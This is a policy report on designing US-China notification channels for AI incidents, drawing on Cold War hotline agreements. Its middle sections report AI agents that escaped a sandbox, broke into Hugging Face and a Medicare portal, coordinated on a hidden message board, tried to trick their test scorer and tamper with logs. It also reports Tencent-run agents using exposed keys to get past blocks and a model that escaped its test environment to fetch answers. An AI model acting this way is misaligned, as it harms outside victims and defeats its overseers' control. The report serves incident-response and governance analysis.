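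In his response, Zheng Lefeng draws lessons from efforts to keep nuclear weapons away from terrorists. Governments controlled scarce materials, made each state responsible for its own companies and citizens, and agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Zheng thinks this system can't be applied directly to AI, because AI is cheap, commercial and easy to copy. He proposes instead that China and the United States agree on red lines for AI and then promote them at the United Nations. He cites the Lima statement on nuclear decisions as a precedent, though he concedes that it was largely symbolic.

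### Cyber operations and nuclear command

Most of these designs don't cover what the two states do to each other, but an accident can look like a state attack. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, by Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, addresses state conduct by pairing an American and a Chinese view of acceptable uses of AI in national security. Jiang calls for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", which matters in cyber operations because an agent may choose its own targets after a person has approved the mission. One government could count that approval as human control while the other does not.

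For cyberspace, Xiao suggests voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled activities that both countries consider unacceptable, and agreed categories of infrastructure to protect. If ports were a protected category, the agent's entry into the crane computers would count as serious even before any cranes stopped.

Sisson told VOA that news of an incident involving nuclear command should quickly reach the leaders of both countries. A technical desk could lose minutes deciding whether the incident was important enough to report to them. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao proposes breaking nuclear systems down into individual steps of deployment and decision and looking for the risks in each. For instance, a faulty AI filter in a missile-warning system could mislead a president even if the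 launch decision stayed in human hands, as the Lima statement requires. Sun expects little openness about nuclear forces in the near term. A leader might therefore tell the other only that an alarm was false and keep the fault secret.

### When to send a warning

Triolo thinks one likely trigger for a notification is an AI agent that gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the governments to concentrate on events that do grave physical or economic damage. His example is a hospital forced to close because an AI system accidentally attacked its computers. Sisson separates accidents or unexpected behavior during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The table applies each idea, read literally, to five invented events.

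| Event | Unauthorized access by an agent (Triolo) | Serious harm (Chan) | Research accident or deliberate attack (Sisson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent enters a port's network, but the cranes keep working | Caught | Missed | Doubtful: an accident, but not in research |
| A model deceives its testers inside a laboratory and reaches no outside network | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| A gang has a model write malicious code, breaks in by hand and shuts down hospitals | Missed | Caught | Caught |
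| A technician gets a chatbot's help with a virus but releases nothing | Missed | Missed | Doubtful: no attack yet |
| Thieves copy the parameters of an unreleased model | Missed, unless an agent did it | Missed until someone causes harm with it | Doubtful: a crime, but perhaps without AI |

Unauthorized access is the easiest condition to check, because server logs can record it and nobody has to estimate the damage. It also happens early in an incident. But it could lead to many messages, and the words "in either country" would cover an American agent that breaks into an American company, as OpenAI's agents did at the AI platform Hugging Face. The US government might consider that a domestic matter that doesn't concern China.

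Chan's condition would produce few but important messages, and they would come too late for a pathogen and often too late for an AI agent. Sisson's categories distinguish kinds of events but don't set how severe an event must be to warrant a message. The most dangerous cases may also be hard to place in either category during the first hours.

None of the three definitions reliably covers the case of the technician with the virus. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents more broadly, to include events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. It treats how far a risk has become real as one of seven choices in designing a reporting system. If a protocol leaves out near misses, the two governments will hear about biological misuse through it only after people fall ill.

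ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported that the American proposal of September concerned incidents that "could threaten national security", which includes near misses. Any event in the table might qualify. But each government would judge for itself what threatens national security, so neither could easily show that the other had failed to give a required warning. Bessent has also spoken of each side warning about incidents that involve its own models. This doesn't settle who should act when a gang in a third country runs an altered Chinese model, whose maker may not know about it.

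Xiao's list of events to communicate is wider still, and includes unexpected behavior by frontier models, large AI failures in critical infrastructure, and vulnerabilities in AI systems. But an official notice about a flaw in a rival's product could easily increase distrust. China's national vulnerability database recently identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then barred its staff from using the model. Xiao gives this as an example of growing distrust.

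The governments could combine several conditions, each triggering a different form of contact. An agent's entry into protected infrastructure might require a technical message within hours. Serious harm might require a call between senior officials, and anything that involves nuclear command might require direct contact between leaders. Near misses inside laboratories could usually wait for the next regular meeting.

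### A specimen notification

The message below is an illustration, and neither government has proposed it. It is about the American company's agent in the Chinese port and assumes that the State Department runs the channel.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Sent 05:15 UTC. The company noticed unusual traffic at 03:00 UTC. The agent probably entered the port's network at about 01:30 UTC. |
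| Type of system | An AI agent that looks for weak points in a private company's own servers. It can write and run code. |
| Networks affected | Crane-scheduling computers at one Chinese port, and the account of one American supplier. A list of the addresses the agent uses is attached. |
| Statement on intent | No US government agency ordered the agent to enter the port's network. The company says it did not do so either. |
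| State of containment | Not contained. The company has cut off the agent's access to its own servers, but the agent still uses the supplier's account. Blocking the attached addresses should keep it out of the port. |
| Contact | State Department duty officer, with a CAISI engineer and an interpreter on the line. |

For the final wording, Elmgren and Koh would draw on existing templates, including a reporting framework from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

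The times show that the agent spent about an hour and a half in the port before its own operator noticed. A rival could learn from this how well American companies watch their systems. The times also show whether Washington met the protocol's deadline, so a government that was late might give only the time it sent the message.

A description of the system reveals something about what it can do. Saying that it can write and run code reveals almost nothing, but naming the underlying model would let Chinese engineers study it and perhaps reproduce the break-in. The company might object to a detailed description for commercial reasons, and American officials might object if the agent had skills covered by their secret benchmark. The port's engineers, however, would want to know what the agent was likely to try next.

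The list of affected networks is the most useful field for defenders, but it can also reveal how the sender learned of the incident. If American intelligence had seen the break-in by watching the port, listing servers the company never mentioned would expose the surveillance. A government would be even more reluctant to report an agent in a military network, because it would have to explain what had happened to any files the agent copied.

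A denial of intent is easy to write but almost impossible to prove. This problem came up for military AI in unofficial US-China talks reported by DefenseScoop (2024). The other side would typically assume that an incident was deliberate, and a country could prove it was an accident only if it had already worked extensively on safety standards and openness about its systems. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recalls a 2015 agreement in which both countries renounced cyber theft "with the intent" of helping their companies compete. Neither country trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement did not last.

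The specimen therefore states only what the US government could find out about itself, and attributes the rest to the company. Even finding that out might take time, since officials would have to ask whether any intelligence agency or contractor was involved. They might prefer to write "under investigation", which is less reassuring than a denial but safer, because they might later have to withdraw a denial.

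The port most needs to know when the agent is "not contained", but reporting this is an embarrassing admission of failure. It might also tempt Chinese engineers to break into the supplier's servers and stop the agent themselves. A government will therefore often want to wait until it can write "contained", by which time the warning has lost most of its value.

Naming a contact reveals the least, though it does show which agency is in charge. A government may hesitate to name one while its ministries are still competing for the role.

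### What to leave out for each danger

This form suits an incident involving an uncontrolled agent, because the receiving side can use technical details immediately and most of them soon go out of date. An incident involving a gang or a pathogen requires different contents.

A report on a threat actor can expose the source of the information. If only three members of an extremist group knew of a plan, and the police arrive the day after the US tells China about it, the group will look for an informant among those three. A record of suspicious conversations with a chatbot may show what behavior an AI company monitors for, and a criminal who obtained the record could avoid that behavior. Sharing names is especially risky because the two governments may disagree about who is a terrorist and who is a political opponent.

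Chan nevertheless wants to share possible identities, whereas Elmgren and Koh would keep intelligence out of their channel. Police could exchange names through their own contacts, but only if both countries consider the conduct a crime. The two governments could then use the AI channel to describe the method, for example that someone is using an altered open-weight model to extort hospitals, and how the attack appears on a network.

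With biological weapons, the examples of prompts and outputs that Chan wants to share may themselves be dangerous. If a chatbot corrected the technician's mistakes, the transcript is a corrected set of instructions. Even a short description of how he got past the model's safeguards would show a reader what to ask. Every additional official who receives the material could leak it, and a government with a secret weapons program could use it.

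A biological notification could instead state the general type of threat, how far the person got, which suppliers he contacted and whether anyone has stopped him. A few specialists with security clearance could discuss the rest in person if necessary. American officials have handled nuclear knowledge with similar care. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting, according to Asia Society. It also worked with Anthropic on a filter for dangerous nuclear questions, and other developers are learning the method, which they can do without receiving the answers the filter is meant to block.

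Asia Society expects biological and nuclear risks to be easier for the two governments to discuss than cyberattacks. Neither government wants non-state actors to have biological or nuclear weapons, while American complaints about Chinese hacking make any discussion of cyber operations delicate.

### How much to ask for

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official who blamed Beijing for the failure in Geneva, wants the talks to do more than prepare for accidents. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as favoring safety agreements that would "likely place some constraints on China's development of AI", together with "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". Triolo does not expect arms control, but he thinks the governments could set up a way to manage crises and agree on red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, stolen models and non-state actors. MacCarthy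 and Schonander argue that both proposals are too ambitious for the next phase of talks.

In the port case, McGuire's approach might bar companies in both countries from deploying an agent this skilled until it passed certain tests. A red line might forbid both countries to let any agent into the other's ports, and China could then accuse the United States of breaking that commitment. Under MacCarthy and Schonander's approach, engineers from each country would explain how they keep agents inside safe environments, and neither government would have any obligation to the other.

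They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. In parallel action, each country takes a precaution because it sees a benefit in doing so, whether or not the other follows. They think the Lima statement worked this way, because both governments already wanted people to control decisions to use nuclear weapons and negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Red lines might come later, once regular contact had restored a minimum of trust.

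Kimmel's poll of experts gives their caution some support. Kimmel asked people who had taken part in official US-China dialogues, and others active in unofficial talks on AI safety, to rate twelve subjects for feasibility and value. The veterans of official talks gave a better than even chance of productive dialogue to only two subjects, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The unofficial group was more hopeful about nearly everything, but the veterans know more about getting both governments to approve a text. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls, non-state actors and nuclear risk ranked highest. Uncontrolled agents did not rank among them, although an incident channel suits that danger best.

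A purely parallel approach has a weakness. MacCarthy and Schonander would allow, perhaps, a commitment to get in touch when something urgent happens, but the two sides would still need to know what counts as urgent, and that is hard to settle without some negotiation. Each government could first announce its own threshold, and officials could then use the regular meetings to bring the two closer.

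McGuire seems to expect less than he would like. After the September summit, he said its limited results might already be near the most that US-China relations would allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

He also agrees with MacCarthy and Schonander that the talks should not cover export controls. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators in New York left chips out. In early September, Xiao also advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, but the Commerce Department did not follow this advice in November.

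## Two breaches by OpenAI agents in 2026 and who was told

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, without anyone at the company having told them to. OpenAI took about a week to notice one breach and almost eight weeks to notice the other. In the specimen notification, the American company notices its agent in the Chinese port after an hour and a half. Most of the dates are now public, so it is possible to work out when a joint protocol would have produced a warning and what it could have contained.

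### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. One of the models was an unreleased research prototype. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox cut off from the internet, but they got online on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they took over parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied internal data and private code. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they were trying to solve their test tasks.

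OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and getting online without permission. A security alert on 27 June led responders to similar activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal server. The responders shut the server down, and hacking tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some signs and failed to act on others.

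Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had hacked it, but it did not know whose they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 20 July, after another alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and OpenAI (2026) announced this publicly on 21 July.

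The date when OpenAI recognized its agent is disputed. Two people told Reuters that it did so on 16 July, when it read Hugging Face's announcement, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. If so, OpenAI kept quiet for four days. OpenAI's report is first-hand and much more detailed, but the later date it gives suits the company.

Hugging Face, the victim, seems to have been the first to notify a government. It had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about the attack. An unnamed person in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* said OpenAI had been in contact with the US government since it learned of the breach. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the contact but gave no date. On 23 July a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed,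 according to CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*. The White House therefore knew within three days of the date OpenAI gives for its own discovery.

### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November, and much of the Australian timeline comes from them. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. After failing to get data from one health agency, the agent broke into a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. The breach took place early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, so some accounts give the earlier date.

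OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack, and had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the message almost 36 hours later and spent several days checking it. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September.

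OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for a technical counterpart.

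Delays in the table run from the first day of each breach. The Medicare disclosure date is an estimate, because The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) says only that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach less than two weeks before the hearing.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 11–13 July | 19 June |
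| Discovery by OpenAI | 20 July, after 9 days | By 12 August, after at most 54 days |
| First notice from OpenAI to the victim | 20 July, after 9 days | 10 September, after 83 days |
| First notice to a government | By 20 July, from Hugging Face to the FBI | 10 September, after 83 days, since the victim was a government agency |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, after 5 days; 21 July by OpenAI, after 10 days | 23 September at the earliest, after at least 96 days |

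OpenAI attributes the whole delay in the Hugging Face case to its failure to recognize what its agents had done. In the Medicare case, it knew for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. A notification deadline could have shortened that period, but shortening the 54 days before it would have required better monitoring. Kwon said that OpenAI now watches its training runs in real time, and that it told New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours.

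A contact point would have helped too. The Medicare email contained useful technical facts, but it took nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office, even though Australia is an American ally. By 18 September, government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The head of cybersecurity at Services Australia planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A US-China protocol would need a similar rule on publicity, because a government that first hears of a break-in from the news may feel that it has to retaliate.

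### Applying the rival thresholds

A US-China protocol would not have covered either event as it happened. The table therefore treats each victim as if it had been in China, and compares each event with the proposed thresholds and with the earlier example of an agent that its operator fails to stop within two hours.

| Threshold | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Triolo: unauthorized access by an agent | Met | Met |
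| Chan: grave physical or economic damage | Not met, on the public evidence | Not met |
| Sisson: accident in AI research, or deliberate attack | Met, arguably by 5 July | Met |
| US proposal: could threaten national security | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Agent not stopped within two hours | Met | Doubtful, since the agent may have finished sooner |

Chan's condition would not have triggered a warning about either breach. Services Australia rated the Medicare incident as "low" impact, but the agency took the portal offline, the government set up a task force, and the breach dominated the headlines. Governments evidently want to hear about some intrusions that do little damage.

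Only Sisson's category of research accidents could have led to a warning before the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI found the compromised internal server six days earlier. But the accident had then affected only one American company, and it is hard to imagine Washington reporting that to Beijing.

Triolo's condition covers both breaches and many other incidents. On 13 May, for instance, an OpenAI agent used a stranger's exposed login to look for a file on Hugging Face. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents with its agents. If a large share of those organizations were in China, a duty officer could have received dozens of notices from one company's review, most about events that were months old.

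Under any of these thresholds, the two governments would also have to decide whether the reporting deadline runs from the event or from its discovery. If it ran from the event, OpenAI would have missed every reasonable deadline in both cases without knowing it. Counting from discovery would give a company that monitors its agents poorly more time than one that monitors them well.

### If the victim had been a Chinese ministry

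If the statistics portal had belonged to a Chinese health ministry and everything else had happened on the same dates, then on 19 June nobody in Washington would have known about the break-in, because nobody at OpenAI did. If Chinese engineers had noticed the intruder in early July and traced it to American servers, Beijing might have used the incident channel to ask for an explanation.

The American duty officer could have asked the intelligence agencies and the armed forces, and eventually replied that none of them had ordered the breach. The officer might also have called OpenAI, but its staff would have found no record of it. The officer could honestly have said only that the US government did not know who was responsible. A denial that any American AI system was involved would have been shown to be false by September.

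OpenAI would have known by 12 August, but no federal law would have required it to tell the US government. If it had acted as it did in Australia, it would have emailed the ministry's public inbox on 10 September. The Chinese government could have learned before the US government that an American company was responsible, and the American contact point might have had to ask the Chinese for a copy of the email.

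As in the specimen notification, Washington could have vouched only for its own agencies and would have depended on OpenAI for the rest. The company could show that it had asked the agent to research medical spending and that the agent had chosen the portal on its own. But the ministry could not confirm this from its logs, and an American system copying internal files from a Chinese ministry closely resembles espionage.

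Independent investigators can improve on this, but slowly. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the Hugging Face breach for METR, a research group that tests AI models, with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and published their report 37 days after OpenAI discovered the breach.

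In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board, and that agents worked for days on ways to trick the program that scored their tests. This supports the view that the attack grew out of a test and that no one ordered it. But a Chinese official who suspected a cover-up could point out that OpenAI decided which dates the investigators would cover and that the agents had tried to tamper with logs.

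The Hugging Face breach might also have been harder to trace if the victim had been Chinese. OpenAI traced it because Hugging Face announced the attack and then compared evidence with OpenAI. A Chinese ministry might have announced nothing, and would probably have refused to discuss stolen credentials with an American company. An incident channel could help because the two governments could exchange lists of addresses and compromised accounts without first agreeing on who was to blame.

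Members of Congress had no better access to information than a foreign government would have had. On 31 July, ten days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to the company to request a briefing. According to Fortune (2026), Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said the company refused to answer.

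### What companies have to report at home

The table compares the duties that come closest to covering such events. The Chinese entry is a general cybersecurity rule that was not written for AI developers.

| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | A "critical safety incident", in most cases one involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
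| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | A safety incident at a large developer, as the act defines it | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | State government |
| European Union (AI Act, Article 55) | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | 15 days, or two days for the most severe | European Commission's AI Office |
| China (national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents) | A relatively serious network incident, for example a leak of more than a million people's data | Four hours for most network operators, one hour for critical infrastructure | Internet regulator; for critical infrastructure, the sector's supervisor and the police |

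OpenAI is based in California, but the state said the Hugging Face hack did not meet its threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The list of incidents in Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) helps explain why. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which sounds closer to what OpenAI's agents did, counts only if the deception increases a catastrophic risk. An analysis by the California State Assembly puts the level for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

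Even a report that met the threshold might not reach Washington. According to Goodwin (2025), California's emergency office may share reports with the federal government but does not have to, and it must consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before it does. The California Legislature's text also exempts the reports from the state's public records law, so a foreign government could not request one to check what Washington had told it.

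If California's 15-day deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it sent the email. But the report would have gone to the California government, and the deadline would not have required OpenAI to notify Australia. OpenAI now wants the state to make developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach other organizations' security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That requirement would address the weeks-long delay before OpenAI learned what its agents had done. The state's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026).

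In September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report under the European duty about a German wiki its agents had hijacked, but would not say when it received the report. Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay". The 15-day and two-day deadlines, which Fortune attributes to Article 55, come from a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the law. It is therefore unclear from the public record whether OpenAI reported the hijacking on time.

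China's rule has by far the shortest deadlines, but it mainly covers organizations that have an incident on their own networks. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese and the damage great enough, the ministry might have had to alert the authorities within hours. A Chinese developer whose agent got into someone else's website and caused little damage might not have to report it.

### Reports about Chinese agents

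The closest Chinese case became public in October 2026. Swarmchasers, a small group of AI safety researchers who had met at a hackathon, said that agents running on servers of the Chinese company Tencent had repeatedly tried to get information from Amap, a map service owned by Tencent's rival Alibaba. The agents were looking for details such as which entrance most visitors to a zoo use. When Amap blocked them, they tried other routes, some using access keys that other people had left exposed online.

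Between 28 September and 8 October the researchers counted 2,818 attempts, most of which failed, according to The Indian Express's *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*. They found no evidence that the agents had broken through Amap's main defenses. However, TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* (2026) reports that at least one exposed key returned real data and that the agents also targeted a cancer statistics page in British Columbia, Canada, which gives the case a small international element.

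Tencent said it had been using the agents to evaluate other companies' models, and that its own Hunyuan models were not involved. It acknowledged unintended browsing but found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination, and promised tighter network controls. The basic event is well supported because Tencent and its critics agree on it. The number of attempts comes from Swarmchasers alone. Tencent's explanation is based largely on its own review, since the researchers traced the activity to Tencent's cloud but could not identify the models.

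Swarmchasers also exchanged messages with the agents while they were running. TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* (2026) reports that the group had lured the agents with hidden text containing false claims, so what the agents wrote about their assignments is weak evidence. Swarmchasers published a first account on 4 October, and the activity continued for four more days. Like the Hugging Face case, this one came to light because someone outside the responsible company noticed it. Alibaba declined to comment, and it is unclear whether anyone told a regulator.

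The claim about Kimi K3, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is weaker. In August the American firm Frontier Security said the model had escaped a test environment designed by Britain's AI Security Institute and found the answers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported the firm's view that Kimi K3 lacked sufficient safeguards. But *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* (Moon, 2026) explains that the environment had a loophole that left GitHub reachable.

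The British institute blamed the way Frontier Security had set up the test, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026). Moonshot declined to comment. The institute's objection is about how to interpret the model's behavior, and does not contradict the claim that Kimi K3 fetched the answers. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Kimi K3 did not attack anyone, so only a threshold that covers unexpected behavior in research would plausibly apply.

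In both cases, it is unclear which government would have to send the warning. Tencent was a Chinese operator testing other developers' models, possibly including American ones, while Frontier Security was an American operator testing a Chinese model. If each government warns only about its own country's models, as Bessent has suggested, Beijing would have to report an accident in Frontier Security's laboratory, even though Moonshot might not know about it and the logs would be in the United States.

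## Cold War and US-China agreements on reporting military incidents

The United States and the Soviet Union also had to decide who should warn whom, but their task was easier because missiles and warships had known owners. Between 1963 and 1989 they agreed on a hotline, a list of events that each had to report, rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea, and permanent offices to handle notices. The United States and China later made similar arrangements, which have worked less well. None of these agreements reduced anyone's weapons, so their record shows roughly what a duty to notify and consult can achieve by itself.

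### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev communicated through diplomatic channels that sometimes delayed messages by many hours. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes Kennedy's advisers puzzling over contradictory letters from Khrushchev and guessing what Moscow wanted. In December the United States proposed a direct link between the two capitals. The Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and the line opened on 30 August.

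The hotline connected teleprinters in the Pentagon and the Kremlin, and each side wrote in its own language. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* (2020), the two governments chose text over phone calls because calls would have depended on rapid translation, while written messages gave leaders time to read carefully before replying. Operators tested the line every day.

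Each government promised to keep its end working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but neither promised to send any. In its proposal, the United States argued that it was neither necessary nor desirable to list in advance the situations in which the two sides might use the link, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. The hotline therefore had contact points but no notification threshold, roughly like the US-China channel for AI incidents after the September summit. Kennedy and Khrushchev could manage without a threshold because a nuclear crisis is hard to miss, but an engineer who sees strange traffic from an unfamiliar server can be much less sure that it warrants calling a foreign government.

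Washington and Moscow also used the hotline for threats and warnings. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, they exchanged about 20 messages. President Lyndon Johnson explained American ship movements in some of his, but the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, threatened military action and warned of a "grave catastrophe". Johnson responded by ordering the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Miller concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse at one critical moment. In 1971 Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, used it to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow during a war between India and Pakistan. In October 2016 Barack Obama used it to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the US election, as War on the Rocks recounts.

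This history suggests that an AI channel would not carry only technical facts, because leaders who have a direct line will use it to accuse and threaten when it suits them. Elmgren and Koh's plan to have civilian specialists run the AI channel might avoid some of this, since a duty officer has less reason than a president to send an ultimatum.

### The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

In 1971 the two governments added a list of events to report. The table summarizes the main duties in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971).

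| Event | Duty | Left to each side's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| An accidental, unauthorized or other unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation | Notify the other side immediately. The owner of the weapon must also try to make it harmless or destroy it. | Whether the incident could create a risk of nuclear war |
| Missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications | Notify the other side immediately | Whether the event could create a risk of nuclear war |
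| A planned missile launch beyond national territory in the direction of the other side | Notify the other side in advance | How far in advance |
| Any other unexplained nuclear incident | Act in a way that reduces the chance of misinterpretation | Whether to send a message or ask for information |

The agreement sets no minimum content for a notice, so a government could comply by sending one sentence about an explosion at a missile base. It also has no procedure for checking whether a notice is true, and consultations take place only "as mutually agreed". These gaps mattered less because the other government mainly needed to know that the explosion was not the start of an attack. A notice about an AI agent has to contain more, because an assurance that nobody meant any harm would not help the port's engineers block the agent.

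The threshold resembles the 2026 American proposal to report AI incidents that "could threaten national security". Under both, a government makes its own estimate of the possible consequences. But the danger of nuclear war is a much higher and clearer bar. Officials who disagree about whether a hacked statistics portal threatens national security might still agree that a missing warhead could start a war.

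The rule on unidentified objects suits AI better than the rest of the agreement because it requires the government that detects something to report it, even without knowing who is responsible. Washington had to tell Moscow if American radar picked up unidentified objects that might cause a war. A similar rule for AI would oblige China to report an unknown agent in the port's computers without waiting for an American company to notice it was missing. In the Medicare case, an early inquiry that listed the agent's addresses might have prompted OpenAI to review its old runs sooner. However, such an inquiry would also show a rival what the detecting government's defenders can see.

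In 1985 the two governments reportedly reached a common understanding that extended consultation under the 1971 agreement to nuclear incidents involving terrorists or unidentified persons. This would be the closest precedent for a similar clause on AI, but it remains unconfirmed. The treaty text contains no such provision. The list of arms control agreements that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency supplied for the Christian Science Monitor's *Geneva Summit. Key nuclear arms control treaties signed by US and USSR* describes the 1971 agreement but does not mention an extension. Neither omission proves much, since the governments could have recorded the understanding separately. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding Related to Paragraph 2 of Section III*, dated 6 June 1985, is easy to confuse with the reported understanding but deals with air defense radars.

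The original wording may already cover some acts by terrorists. The duty to notify applies to an "unauthorized" or "unexplained" incident and does not require the weapon to belong to either government. If a stolen bomb were about to explode in a third country, both governments might have to warn each other. A similar AI clause covering incidents of unknown origin would include a criminal gang's AI agent, and officials could send a message before identifying the gang.

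### Rules for ships and aircraft

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped into each other, and their aircraft made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. According to the Federation of American Scientists, ships had to avoid collisions, stay out of each other's formations and keep a safe distance when spying on each other. Crews were not to simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over the other side's ships or shine lights on their bridges. A 1973 protocol also forbade simulated attacks on nonmilitary ships.

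The agreement required ships to use recognized international signals when they maneuvered near each other. In its first year, the two navies also created a special set of signals so that captains could understand each other's intentions. A navy normally had to give three to five days' notice before an action that might endanger ships or aircraft. The navies exchanged information about incidents through naval attachés, the officers who represented each navy in the other's capital, and delegations met every year to discuss what had gone wrong.

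The two sides never agreed on fixed distances between ships, and the dispute was still open 45 years later, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The agreement worked anyway because officers could argue about particular encounters at the annual review. Negotiators for an AI protocol may not need a perfect definition of an incident either, provided that engineers meet often enough to discuss unclear cases.

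*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the review went ahead in 1980 despite tensions between the two countries. In April, a few months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, USS Harlan County was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The US Navy complained of eight incidents in a little over two weeks, and its chief considered postponing the review in Moscow. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach, and that the review existed to deal with such violations. The Americans went to Moscow in May. They declined the usual lavish social outings in protest at the invasion, though their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

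The navies also kept the reviews private. The American staff had a stamp for documents that only the two sides should see. An American diplomat who attended in the mid-1980s recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had broken the agreement and promising to punish him. The admiral would probably not have said this in front of reporters.

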